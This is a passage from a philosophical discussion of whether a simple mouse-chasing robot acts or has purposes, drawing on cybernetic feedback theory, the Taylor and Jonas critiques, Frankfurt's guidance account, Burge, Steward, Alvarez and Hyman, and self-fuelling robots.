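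The paper is also inconsistent about how much feedback a purpose needs. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback" has two meanings here. A signal from the goal may only trigger the behaviour, as the sight of the frog does for the snake, or it may keep correcting the behaviour until the end.

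### Stored energy and rising air

The robot's turn is active by the 1943 definition, even though its owner charged the battery last night, because the warmth of the mouse does not drive the wheels. A cat's pounce is active in the same way, although it uses energy from yesterday's food. If this is what moving by one's own power means, the robot moves by its own power. A sceptic who objects to the battery needs a stricter sense of "own power", such as one that requires the thing to get its own fuel.

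However, the definition cannot be used to pick out agents. Under it, a buzzard circling on rising air as it looks for voles is passive, while a battery-powered fan is active. Rosenblueth and Wiener later loosened the link between energy and purpose. In 1950, as Nahas notes, they allowed that passive behaviour can be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

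The distinction between what powers a movement and what steers it is still useful. It helps answer the self-movement objection that the robot's turn begins in the mouse. The mouse's warmth determines which way the robot turns, but it does not power the turn. The sight of a bird plays a similar part in the cat's pounce.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, describes an even simpler case of apparent self-movement. People say that the valve in a toilet cistern turns itself off when the cistern has refilled. The rising water lifts a float, which closes the valve. But the water rises only because the valve is open, so through this loop the valve does, in a sense, close itself. If such a loop were enough for self-movement, the hunting robot would have it, but so would the cistern valve. Self-movement can therefore distinguish agents from other things only if it requires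 more than a loop.

### Correcting a heading

Engineers use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to it as input. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant only negative feedback, the kind that turns Braitenberg's crossed vehicle towards the lamp.

Suppose a torpedo is heading 40 degrees to the right of its target. At regular intervals it measures this error and turns toward the target by k times that amount. Each correction multiplies the error by (1 − k), so after n corrections the error is 40 × (1 − k)ⁿ degrees. A negative error means the torpedo is pointing to the left of the target.

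| Size of correction, k | Successive errors in degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | The torpedo comes round smoothly |
| 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | One turn puts it on course |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 | It swings past the target, by less each time |
| 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 | It swings from side to side indefinitely |
| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 | It swings wider each time and misses |

The errors shrink only if k is between 0 and 2. If k were negative, the torpedo would turn further away from its target at every step. That would be positive feedback, which also makes a loudspeaker howl when a microphone is too close.

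Delay can also ruin a correction. Suppose k is 1.5, which works when the readings are fresh, but each turn depends on a reading from one step earlier. The first turn takes the torpedo from 40 to −20. The next should bring it back to the right, but it still uses the reading of 40, so the torpedo turns another 60 degrees to the left and ends up at −80. The errors after that are −50, 70 and 145. A correction that arrives after the error has changed sides adds to the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they wrote that poorly damped feedback can become positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

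Scientists distrusted explanations by purpose partly because such explanations seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A future hit cannot turn a torpedo's rudder now, and it may never happen. In the calculation above, each turn depends only on a present or past error, so no future cause is needed. *The Engineering of Purpose* credits the 1943 paper with this solution, in which present causes have present effects and the causation runs in a circle.

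The paper's remarks on causes are more puzzling, since it says that purposefulness is quite independent of causality. Nahas thinks this most likely means that purpose belongs to the study of a thing's behaviour in its surroundings, and causes to the study of its internal workings. Whether or not that reading is right, the paper holds that a system can be both teleological and deterministic. Purpose in this sense does not require Steward's power to settle what happens, so someone who thinks that action does require it can accept everything the paper says about torpedoes and still deny that a torpedo acts.

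### A glass of water

The torpedo that overcorrects has a human counterpart. Wiener recalled that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a patient reaching for something like a pencil would overshoot it and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors often found in people with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull.

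The paper describes a patient who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand begins to swing, and the swings get wider as the glass nears his mouth, until the water spills. This so closely resembled a machine with undamped feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

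The comparison is good evidence that people use feedback to guide their hands. It is weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback, because the patient still wants to drink even though the guidance of his hand has broken down. Unlike Davidson's climber, he is trying to do something, and his attempt goes wrong.

Rosenblueth and colleagues treated purpose as separate from the movements that serve it. When we decide to drink, they wrote, we choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. They thought this explained why physiologists had made so little progress in understanding voluntary action. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but does not create a purpose.

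This argument fits poorly with the rest of the paper. The paper's stated method is to examine only inputs and outputs, but its argument that purposes are real relies on our awareness of our own voluntary activity, a kind of evidence nobody has about a torpedo.

### Where the mouse will be

Feedback also works better for some hunters than for others, and the cat's advantage can be calculated. Suppose a mouse is running east along a wall at 3 metres per second, and a cat that runs at 5 metres per second is 4 metres due south of it. If the cat heads about 37 degrees east of north, it covers 3 metres east and 4 metres north in one second, and meets the mouse 3 metres along the wall from where the mouse started.

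A cat that always ran straight at the mouse's present position would follow a curve and take 1.25 seconds to catch it, by which time the mouse would have run 3.75 metres. If there were a hole in the wall 3.5 metres along, the mouse would escape this cat but not the one that predicts its path. The hunting robot would do no better than the cat that follows, even if it were as fast and turned instantly, because it responds only to where the mouse is now.

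The robot cannot predict the mouse's path because it would have to compare readings from different times, and its circuit keeps none. Other machines can make predictions. The anti-aircraft project attempted this kind of prediction, and Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that examples of predictive machines are easy to find. They also wrote that a rat or a dog probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of the gap between human beings and other mammals.

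### What a definition lets in

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the paper's definitions were far too broad. His attack appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, followed by a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor. The reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, opens with the complaint that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the original paper.

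Some of Taylor's points in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) were about wording. He observed that a still object counts as behaving if the things around it are moving, because its relation to its surroundings is changing. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

That reading makes it very easy to have a goal. A clockwork car that runs down against the leg of a sofa has used stored energy to reach a final condition in which it has a definite position relative to the sofa. Nothing in the definition rules out touching the sofa as its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the car's behaviour was not teleological because it received no signals from the sofa, but their argument would then depend on feedback rather than on purpose in general.

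The feedback test also counts too many things as goal-directed, such as the marble in its bowl. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Only the woodpecker is directed at a goal, yet the further the pendulum is from the bottom of a small swing, the more strongly gravity accelerates it back, so the gap drives the correction, as it does in the torpedo. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and looks to value, meaning what is good, for the difference between the two cases. Rosenblueth and Wiener made the problem harder for themselves by accepting the compass needle as purposeful, since a needle swinging to the north is very like a pendulum swinging to the bottom.

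Taylor also pointed out that people and animals pursue goals that do not exist. Someone can search the house for a letter that burned last week, and a cat can wait all afternoon at an empty mousehole. If purpose requires signals from the goal, neither has a purpose, because a burnt letter and an absent mouse give off no signals.

A defender of feedback can answer part of this objection. A thermostat set to 21 degrees in a cold room compares the present temperature with its setting, and so works towards a temperature the room does not have. Similarly, a machine could store a description of a letter and search until something matched it. But the goal would then depend on what was stored inside the machine, and the 1943 method was supposed to identify purposes without looking inside.

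In his rejoinder, Taylor also returned to his doubt that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly relying on human purposes. The torpedo's goal might be to sink the ship, to touch the hull, or to keep the noise equal in its two microphones. All three descriptions fit a successful run, and we favour the first because we know that navies buy torpedoes to sink ships.

Control theory has a better answer to this than the 1943 paper did. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a natural control system can be organised only around how its actions affect its own inputs, because no other effects could matter to it. This favours the third description of the torpedo. If something makes the noise unequal, the torpedo turns until it is equal again, and it would do the same for a loudspeaker towed behind the ship. By the same reasoning, the hunting robot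 controls the difference between its two heat readings. It therefore has a goal that does not depend on what any observer wants, but that goal is to balance the readings rather than to catch a mouse.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's own example was a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver. They argued that if observers can recognise a purpose from behaviour in one case, they can do so in the other. The 1943 paper had already said that no one had yet found a qualitative difference between organisms and machines that would require separate methods for studying them.

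Taylor replied with his own definition: behaviour is purposeful if the thing desires some future object or state of affairs and behaves in a way it believes will help bring that about. The human driver wants to hit the man and believes that steering left will do it. The mechanical controls have no desires, so the two cars differ even if they follow identical paths.

This definition easily accounts for the burnt letter, because people can want and believe in things that do not exist. It also explains why we can usually say what we are trying to do without first watching ourselves do it. But Taylor used "belief" very broadly. He was willing to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about the chair. In that sense, the robot's wiring might amount to a belief too, so the argument returns to what having a belief requires.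 The exchange therefore shows that feedback is too common to be all there is to purpose, but it does not show that machines cannot have purposes.

### Whose goal does the torpedo miss?

Three years later the philosopher Hans Jonas made a deeper objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics*, though he first conceded that a torpedo differs from a planet. The sun's gravity pulls a planet around its orbit, whereas the ship's noise acts only as a signal, and the torpedo's own machinery moves the rudder in response.

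This concession partly solves the equilibrium problem. If a mechanic swapped the leads from the torpedo's two microphones, the same noise would make it turn away from the ship. Nobody could rewire a pendulum to swing up and away from its resting point, because gravity both determines where the pendulum will go and moves it there. The compass needle is like the pendulum, so Rosenblueth and Wiener would have done better to leave it out. Signals control the torpedo, the hunting robot and the cat, but not most things that settle into equilibrium.

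Jonas denied that feedback is enough for purpose. The word "end" can mean either where something stops or what someone aims at, and he argued that a final state is not by itself an end in the second sense. Feedback may explain how a machine reliably reaches a certain state, but it does not follow that the machine was aiming at that state.

He also did not think that a machine could fail on its own account. If the torpedo misses the ship, it fails to achieve our goal. Suppose that it homes in on the propellers of the submarine that launched it and sinks the submarine. The feedback worked perfectly, because every correction reduced the error, and the run was a disaster only for the people in the submarine. A fox that misses a hare, by contrast, has failed to get something that it wanted, whatever anyone else had in mind.

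The torpedo with k set at 2.5 does not fail by a standard of its own, even though its circuit registers a growing error. The circuit handles 135 degrees exactly as it handles 5, by multiplying it by 2.5 and turning. We call the number an error because we know what the circuit is for. The patient's damaged nerves also do just what damaged nerves do, but the spilt water is a failure because he wanted to drink it. If his hand swung in the same way but he wanted nothing, the water would still spill, and no one would have failed at anything.

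Jonas argues convincingly that feedback is not enough for having a purpose. His argument does not show that a machine could never have one, because a machine might have more than feedback. Jonas traced an animal's wants to its metabolism, which it must keep going to exist, and he thought nobody could understand purpose without first-hand experience of being alive.

In a 2023 reassessment, the philosopher Carl Sachs accepted the criticism but not this last step. He agreed that cybernetics had failed to give a scientific account of purpose, but argued that more recent work on the organisation of living things does give one. On that approach, purpose depends on the physical fact that an organism's parts and processes maintain one another. If Sachs is right, a sceptic can say what the torpedo lacks without appealing to inner experience, and an engineer can in principle ask whether a different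 machine would have it.

Nahas takes the objection further, arguing that a goal must belong to an agent, and that the purposes of artefacts depend on the agents who make and use them. Agents, on this account, are systems that pursue a way of life, as a fox does by feeding, hiding and raising its young. The torpedo's purpose would then be real but derived from its makers and users, as a knife's is. This view cannot settle by itself whether the hunting robot acts, because it requires us to find out whether something is an agent before we credit it with goals of its own. A sceptic who relied on it would still need independent grounds for saying that the robot has no way of life. Those grounds are not hard to find, since the robot can only circle, chase and stop.

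### Being hungry and giving up

Feedback explains how a hunter can keep following an animal that moves unpredictably, and why it can reach the same place by a different route each time. It does not explain why the hunter is after that animal. The torpedo's chase is unconnected to anything else the torpedo needs or does, and the torpedo will continue until it hits something or runs out of fuel. O'Brien's cat, by contrast, stopped stalking the pigeon when she noticed a dog.

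A supporter of cybernetics could try to explain this with more feedback. The body controls its temperature and blood pressure by feedback, and hunger might be part of a similar loop, in which a shortage of energy sets off a search for food. In a robot built on this plan, a low battery would start the chase, a full one would stop it, and a large warm shape would override both signals. Such a robot would break off a chase for something like the cat's reasons, and its chases would serve a further goal.

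However, somebody would also have set the further goal by choosing the battery level at which the robot starts to hunt, so Jonas's question about who has failed could apply to the battery too. Adding a third loop to adjust the second would only postpone the question. The answer might change if the robot needed its catch to keep working, since a missed mouse would then be a loss for the machine as well as for its owner.

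Even then, the loops might not match the way a cat hunts. Well-fed cats stalk birds and bring home mice that they do not eat, so low energy cannot be the only thing that starts a chase. A cat seems to want the mouse as well as the meal, and a loop that steers it towards the mouse does not explain why it wants the mouse.

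## A spider, a puppet and a remote-controlled robot

A feedback loop turns the hunting robot's wheels towards the mouse, but a similar loop closes the valve in a toilet cistern. A sceptic can therefore accept the engineers' account of feedback and still deny that the robot moves itself. To judge that objection, we need to know what makes a movement belong to the thing that moves, and the best-known test case is a spider.

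### A spider on strings

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs move in exactly the same way because a child is pulling strings tied to them. As Steward explains, we attribute the leg movements to the first spider but not to the second. The same contrast seems to hold between a woman who raises her arm and a woman whose arm somebody else lifts. We can draw it for spiders without knowing whether they have beliefs or intentions.

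Frankfurt used the example to argue against theories that explain action by its mental causes. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between acting and having something merely happen to them.
2. The contrast in the lives of people is the same.
3. Spiders do not have intentions.
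4. Therefore intention does not explain the contrast in spiders.
5. Therefore intention does not explain the contrast in people either.

The lecture suggests challenging the claim that the two contrasts are the same. Perhaps spiders and people both act, but what makes a spider's movement an action differs from what makes a person's movement one. In that case, the spider example would show little about human action, but it would still matter for the hunting robot, which is more like a spider than a person.

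*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks instead whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions, and points readers to Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's work on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, Frankfurt could choose a simpler animal. But the simpler the animal, the less obvious it is that it acts at all. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any contrast to explain in a single-celled creature.

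Frankfurt himself explained the contrast in terms of guidance. In a passage that Di Nucci (2013) quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, he wrote that behaviour is purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and when whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. An independent mechanism must be ready to make the correction. If a gust blows a spider off its path, the spider's nerves and muscles, not the gust, explain why it comes back.

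The robot's chase is purposive by this definition. When the mouse darts left, its movement explains why the two heat readings differ, but we need the circuit to explain why the robot then turns left rather than right.

A mechanism can also guide a movement without changing it. Frankfurt imagined a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. Gravity alone moves the car, but the driver still guides it because he is ready and able to intervene. Similarly, if the mouse runs straight ahead, the robot's readings match and the circuit makes no correction. The circuit still guides the robot because it would change the wheel speeds if the mouse swerved.

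But not all purposive movement is action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. Carafa reports that Frankfurt counted this as purposive but not as something the person does, because some mechanism in the body, rather than the person, guides it. Frankfurt therefore needed to distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* objects that he left this distinction unclear. A web's structure guides the spider walking on it, and a cattle grid guides the steps of someone crossing it, but neither kind of guidance comes from the walker. It is hard to say whether the circuit's guidance of the hunting robot is the robot's own, or whether the circuit is like the mechanism that widens a pupil.

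### Pushing, steering and letting go

Suppose the owner gives the hunting robot a radio receiver and a switch that disconnects the heat sensors. The owner can push the robot to a mouse by hand, steer it there by radio, or leave it to chase the mouse. With practice, the owner could make it follow the same path at the same speed in all three cases.

| How the robot reaches the mouse | What powers the movement | What corrects the course if the mouse darts |
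|---|---|---|
| The owner pushes it | The owner's arm | The owner's eyes and arm |
| The owner steers it by radio | The battery | The owner's eyes and thumbs |
| It chases the mouse | The battery | The heat sensors and the circuit |

The spider on strings is like the pushed robot, because the child supplies both the force and the direction. The radio-controlled robot moves on its own stored energy, which is all that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required for active behaviour, but it is still a puppet because someone else steers it.

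The same is true of animals. If an experimenter could move a spider's legs by sending pulses to its nerves, the spider's muscles would supply the energy, but few people would say that the spider was walking. Frankfurt's contrast therefore depends on where the corrections come from, not where the energy comes from. This supports the view that the hunting robot acts, since nobody outside it corrects its movements while it chases a mouse.

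The sceptics whom Berkich describes would reply that somebody outside the robot is still in charge. They hold that a Mars rover can only extend the roboticist's agency, because its design ties it to its maker. This is convincing for a robot steered by radio, but less so for one that runs on its design alone. Strings and radio signals transmit what the person in control is doing now, whereas the hunting robot's designer may be asleep during the chase and cannot correct a single turn. The designer did choose the rule that produces the turns, but that raises the question of whose goal the robot is pursuing, which is separate from what moves it.

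Suppose the owner leaves the robot to hunt but keeps hold of the radio control, ready to take over if it heads for the stairs, and never has to. It is then harder to say who guides the robot. By the standard of the coasting driver, the owner guided the whole chase because the owner was ready and able to intervene, but the circuit also guided it by that standard.

Di Nucci makes a related argument, that Frankfurt's guidance account is incompatible with an example Frankfurt gave in 1969. In the example, an agent does something unaided while somebody else stands by, ready to make the agent do it if necessary. Frankfurt held that the agent could be responsible for the act despite having no alternative. For the robot, however, it may be enough to allow that two things can guide one movement, just as a dog on a slack lead is walking even though its owner could pull it back at any moment.

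### Acting without a mind

Hauser compares a robot that raises its arm with one whose arm somebody else lifts, and with one whose arm jerks upwards because of a short circuit, as a person's might during a seizure. Hauser thinks the robot acts in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning purposefully, only when it raises its arm to do something, such as flip a switch and turn on a light. If the light alerts a prowler, the robot does that inadvertently, like the person who came home and alerted a burglar.

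Full-blooded action lies between two other kinds. The weaker kind is causing something to happen, as the wind does when it uproots a tree. The stronger kind is action planned deliberately, which competent adults sometimes perform and for which they are fully responsible in law. Hauser does not think computers can act deliberately, but he points out that we do not expect children or animals to either, and we still think they have minds.

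Hauser separates what a machine does purposefully from what it does incidentally by asking what it would do if things were different. His printer is east of his computer, so whenever the computer starts the printer, it also sends electric signals east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still start it but would no longer send signals east. The computer therefore starts the printer purposefully and sends signals east only incidentally. The hunting robot passes a similar test. When a mouse is in front of the fridge, the robot drives towards both. If the mouse runs to the stove, the robot turns away from the fridge and follows the mouse.

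However, this test is too easy to pass. A stream that runs east down a hillside would run west if the hill sloped the other way, so it seems to run downhill purposefully and east only incidentally. Searle had given a similar warning that if we take talk of machines acting literally, we must also take literally the claim that water "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill.

Hauser replied that we can tell literal descriptions from figurative ones. It sounds literal to say that an operating system recognised a print command, and figurative to say that it erased someone's files out of hatred. But these examples show only how people talk about computers. Frankfurt's definition gives a better reason to exclude the stream. A change in the slope would both divert the stream and explain its new course, whereas the robot has a separate mechanism that makes its corrections.

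In *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, Gunderson (1994) agreed with Hauser that programmed machines that propel themselves can act in the full sense of the word. But he denied that this is evidence that they have minds.

Searle, Hauser and Gunderson disagree about three claims that cannot all be true: that action in the full sense requires a mind, that some machines act in this sense, and that no machine has a mind. Searle denied that the machines act. Hauser thinks they have some mental properties. Gunderson denied that action requires a mind. He argued that, given our strong conviction that these machines are not conscious, what they do shows that acts such as detecting and calculating do not require mental properties.

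Hauser (1994), in *Propositional Actitudes*, answered that such performances are good evidence of mental properties unless something outweighs them. He thought consciousness could not outweigh them because the facts about it are too disputed and its connection with the rest of the theory is too weak.

Gunderson's position fits the hunting robot better than Hauser's does. We know everything that happens between the robot's sensors and its wheels, and none of it looks like thinking or feeling. If its chase is an action in the full sense, it seems more likely that such action doesn't require a mind than that a pair of crossed wires gives the robot one. Hauser's inference would be more persuasive for a machine whose behavior was harder to explain without mentioning beliefs.

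### What "self-caused" can mean

The objection that the robot's motion is not self-caused is hard to assess because "self-caused" can mean several things. The table below applies four of these meanings to the robot, a reflex and an animal.

| Meaning of "self-caused" | The robot turns towards a mouse | A person's pupil widens in the dark | A spider walks towards a fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause lies inside | Partly, since warmth sets off the circuit | Partly, since dimmer light sets off the reflex | Partly, since the fly sets off the approach |
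| The thing guides the movement | Yes, if the circuit's guidance counts as the robot's | No, a mechanism in the body does | Yes, according to Frankfurt |
| The whole is the source, not just a part | Disputed | No | Yes, on most views |
| Nothing earlier fixed the movement | No | Probably not | Nobody knows |

The robot and the spider both move because of causes inside them. But an inner cause is not enough for action, because a short circuit inside the robot can jerk its arm upwards without the robot acting. A sceptic might also require that the cause begin inside. On this view, the robot merely passes on what it received from the mouse and the wall socket.

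John Locke argued along these lines about billiard balls in the seventeenth century. When one ball sets another moving, he wrote, it loses as much motion as the other gains, so it transfers motion without producing any. Locke thought we get a clear idea of producing motion only from moving our own bodies at will. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman replies that if this argument worked, it would show that people do not act either. The total amount of energy stays the same when someone raises an arm, just as when two balls collide, so a person would have to perform a miracle to produce motion in the sense Locke's argument requires.

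The same reply protects the robot, since neither it nor a cat adds to the energy it takes in.

Guidance is a better candidate. It excludes the short circuit and includes both the walking spider and, apparently, the robot. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems in the versions of the theory that later philosophers developed from Frankfurt's account, and favors another of his claims, that actions and mere bodily movements are inherently different. Anyone who accepts a guidance theory must also explain why the widening of a pupil is not an action. The natural explanation is that part of the person, rather than the whole person, guides the pupil.

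### Whole animals and their parts

When someone raises an arm, events in the brain make the muscles contract. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, think that parts of the person's body cause the brain events, while the person causes the arm to rise. They are unsure whether the person or the body parts cause the muscle contractions, and suspect that the boundary is vague. We can divide up the robot in much the same way. Its left sensor sends a stronger signal and its right motor speeds up, but the whole robot turns towards the mouse, and we wouldn't describe the motor as chasing it.

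The philosopher Tyler Burge made the distinction between whole and part central to what he calls primitive agency. He thought other philosophers had made agency too intellectual, and he wanted an account that covered creatures without beliefs or intentions. Pollon (2019) explains in *Agency in the Natural World* that Burge began with examples that seem plainly active, such as swimming, eating, mating, navigating, caring for young and catching prey. By this standard, a spider hunting a fly and a paramecium swimming through pond water both act.

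Burge said that these cases involve functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism. The behaviour must come from the organism's "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. He meant this as a guide rather than a strict definition. A paramecium, for example, turns its whole body to point its gullet at the food when it eats, but the whole animal does nothing when proteins pass through its membrane.

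The requirement excludes two sorts of event. Small jumps of the eyes and the simplest reflexes are not behaviour in Burge's sense, because we attribute them only to parts of the animal. Shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer's freezing in headlights are behaviour by the whole animal and have useful functions, but Burge calls them passive because they do not normally come from the central capacities.

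Pollon mainly objects that Burge never adequately explains what these capacities are. For larger animals, Burge points to the central nervous system. But the brain also controls shivering and coughing, so these would count as actions after all.

For a single-celled creature, the obvious counterpart is the nucleus. The nucleus helps to regulate almost everything the cell does, so this standard would again count too much as action, including digestion. Requiring the nucleus to control the behaviour directly would exclude too much. Many algae swim towards or away from light, and the nucleus does not direct their turns. When light reaches their sensors, charged particles flow into the cell and change the beat of the hair-like structures that propel it. These turns would not count as actions, although swimming is one of Burge's main examples of action.

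Burge could restrict the central capacities of larger animals to the cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain. This would include swimming and caring for young but exclude shivering. But the hemispheres work largely by representing the world and planning movements. His account would then depend on mental representation, which he wanted to avoid, and the paramecium would no longer qualify as an agent.

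A defender might insist that Burge's examples are sound and that biologists will eventually find out what they have in common. Pollon replies that this would make the account trivial, because no discovery could then count against it.

These objections show that no single organ separates action from other behaviour, but there may still be a difference between an action such as swimming and a sneeze. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler looks for that difference by using experimental research in psychology to explain what guidance by an individual is.

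Pollon proposes that the most basic agency is moving towards the best overall place to be, given several features of the surroundings that matter to the organism and often compete. This clarifies the idea that the whole organism is the source of a movement. If a creature has to trade off light against warmth, for example, its response to either one alone cannot determine where it goes.

The hunting robot does not qualify as an agent under either account, for different reasons. Burge's account covers only organisms and ties their functions to surviving long enough to mate. It excludes the robot from the start, so it gives a sceptic no independent argument. If we drop that restriction, it is unclear how to apply the account, because the robot has a single steering circuit and so no centre to contrast with its periphery.

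A more informative reason, on Pollon's account, is that the robot steers by only one feature of its surroundings, warmth, and has nothing to weigh against it. Braitenberg's Vehicle 3c, which responds to four features at once, comes closer to agency, although it has no biological needs for its movements to serve.

### What is left to settle

A sceptic could accept that the whole robot guides its own turns and still object that earlier events fix every one of them. Once the mouse has moved, the circuit allows the wheels only one response. Steward's view that an agent must settle what happens supports this objection. If earlier events fix a movement, she argues, we should attribute it to those events and to what goes on in the creature's parts. She compares such a creature to an unconscious person thrown off a building, whose body moves but who is not the agent of the fall.

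This is why she groups the paramecium with robots and self-driving cars rather than with the wandering cow. Citing experiments from the 1920s and 1930, she says she would not be surprised if a manageable number of factors predicted nearly everything a paramecium does. She suggests that we may be more inclined to think the cow has some freedom, though a limited one, since it cannot decide not to graze.

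The comparison needs more support than this inclination. A few factors predict the paramecium's movements, but this may show only that the paramecium is simple. If ten thousand factors fixed the cow's path, nobody could predict where it would go, but the cow would settle its path no more than the paramecium does. Some philosophers of biology also reject the low view of single-celled organisms. Fulda argues that their behavior is too adaptive for us to regard them as mere machines, even though they lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinking creatures.

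One attraction of Steward's approach is that it allows for actions with no mental cause. When people absent-mindedly scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery, Steward thinks they are acting, though they may neither intend nor want to do these things. The causal theory has trouble with such cases because it requires every action to be caused by a belief and a desire, or by an intention. But Frankfurt can account for them too, since a hand fiddling with a ring adjusts to the ring's position. These cases therefore count against the causal theory without showing that action requires anything undetermined.

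The requirement also makes the existence of agents depend on physics. If physicists proved that earlier conditions fix everything that happens, then on Steward's view no spider, cow or person would ever have acted. Yet a walking spider would still be obviously different from a spider on strings. Steward could reply that the difference had turned out to matter less than we thought, because the past had been pulling the walking spider's strings all along. But the past can't respond to what the spider does, as a child holding the strings can by pulling harder.

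Di Nucci points out that guidance does not need this kind of openness. He suggests understanding guidance as an ability to intervene, correct and hold back, and something can have an ability it never uses. A glass in a padded box is fragile even if earlier events guarantee that nobody will ever drop it. Similarly, the robot driving straight at a mouse would have turned if the mouse had swerved, even if nothing could have made this mouse swerve.

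Adding chance does not produce settling. Suppose the owner fits the robot with a device that counts particles from a radioactive source, and nothing fixes the count in advance. When the robot loses sight of a mouse, it circles left if the count is even and right if it is odd. Its direction is no longer fixed in advance, but the robot has no more control over it than before. O'Brien's computer, with its 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire, had the same problem.

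Steward agrees that chance is not enough. Elsewhere, she has appealed to top-down causation, in which a whole affects what its parts do.

A version of the robot could keep a record of its searches and use it to influence the generator, so that it usually circles to the side where it has found the most mice. This robot would have a better claim to be the source of its turn. But the record is what strengthens the claim, and it would do so just as much if the robot always turned to the more successful side. Steward could answer that, without some openness, the record and the circuit would produce the turn and leave nothing for the robot to do. That answer works only if what a robot does is something more than what its parts do together. If it is, a sceptic still has to show that the cow has this extra power and the robot lacks it.

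### Acid and zinc

Alvarez and Hyman reject the assumption that only living things can be agents. For them, an agent is something or someone that makes things happen, and an action is an agent's causing of an event. On this view, oxygen acts when it rusts iron, and acid acts when it dissolves zinc, although neither has a purpose.

Taylor, who had criticized the 1943 paper about purpose, later argued that only self-moving beings are agents and that inanimate things are always acted upon. He pointed out that it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" an acid whether it dissolves zinc. According to Alvarez and Hyman, the acid still has the power to dissolve zinc and uses it, and Taylor's point shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to do so.

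They also hold that the same thing can both act and be acted upon. A boxer acts when he lands a punch and is acted upon when he takes one. Likewise, the mouse's warmth acts on the robot's sensors, and the robot acts on the mouse by bumping into it. The robot can still act even though something else set it moving.

Hyman argues that this way of talking is literal, unlike calling the sea cruel. "Grind" means the same thing whether a cook is grinding meat or a bird's gizzard is grinding seeds, and "build" means the same thing whether Paul is building a shed or wasps are building a nest. We normally assume that Paul knows what he is doing because of what we know about people, not because of the verb. Some verbs, such as "murder", do require a state of mind, which is why a shark can kill a swimmer but not murder one.

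If Alvarez and Hyman are right, the robot acts, but so do many things that do not even appear to hunt. The robot acts when it flattens the rug, even if its owner is pushing it across the kitchen by hand, and a spider on strings acts when it shakes the web. This broad notion of action cannot capture Frankfurt's contrast, but Alvarez and Hyman do not suggest that it makes all agents alike. The man who drops the zinc into the acid can choose whether to do so, and for a reason, which makes him a different kind of agent from the acid. The remaining question is therefore which kind of action the robot's chase is.

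The robot turns to follow a mouse that changes direction, whereas acid dissolves the zinc that touches it but does nothing to reach a piece that has rolled away. But the robot cannot choose to leave a mouse alone, and it has no reasons for chasing one. It seems to belong somewhere between the acid and the man, where Hauser places full-blooded but undeliberate action.

Hyman's point about verbs suggests that "follow" and "bump into" are like "build", and the robot does both. "Hunt" is more like "murder", because hunting a mouse requires trying to catch one. A sceptic can therefore accept that the robot guides itself as it follows the mouse, but deny that it hunts, arguing that it is not trying to do anything.

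## Robots that catch their own fuel

One reason to doubt that the hunting robot is trying to catch mice is that it gains nothing from them. Its owner charges the battery however many mice it touches, whereas a cat that lives by hunting must catch something or starve. According to the objection from external energy, this difference is decisive because a thing acts only if it moves by its own power. But some engineers have tried to build robots that fetch their own energy, and their work helps show how much of the objection would remain if nobody had to charge the battery.

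### Slugs for fuel

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built the forerunners of these robots in Bristol in the late 1940s. His "tortoises" were small three-wheeled machines with a light sensor and a shell that registered bumps. With a full battery, a tortoise approached moderate light but turned away from bright light. When the battery ran low, it stopped turning away, so it could follow a bright lamp into its hutch and connect to a charger. The tortoise could recharge itself when it needed to, but it relied on a supply that Walter had set up.

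Half a century later, another group in Bristol set out to build robots that needed no charger. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999) described a plan for robots that would live on farmland, hunt slugs and ferment them into biogas to run a generator. The group held that most mobile robots are "not truly autonomous", because people must at some point supply them with energy or information, whereas even the simplest animals look after themselves.

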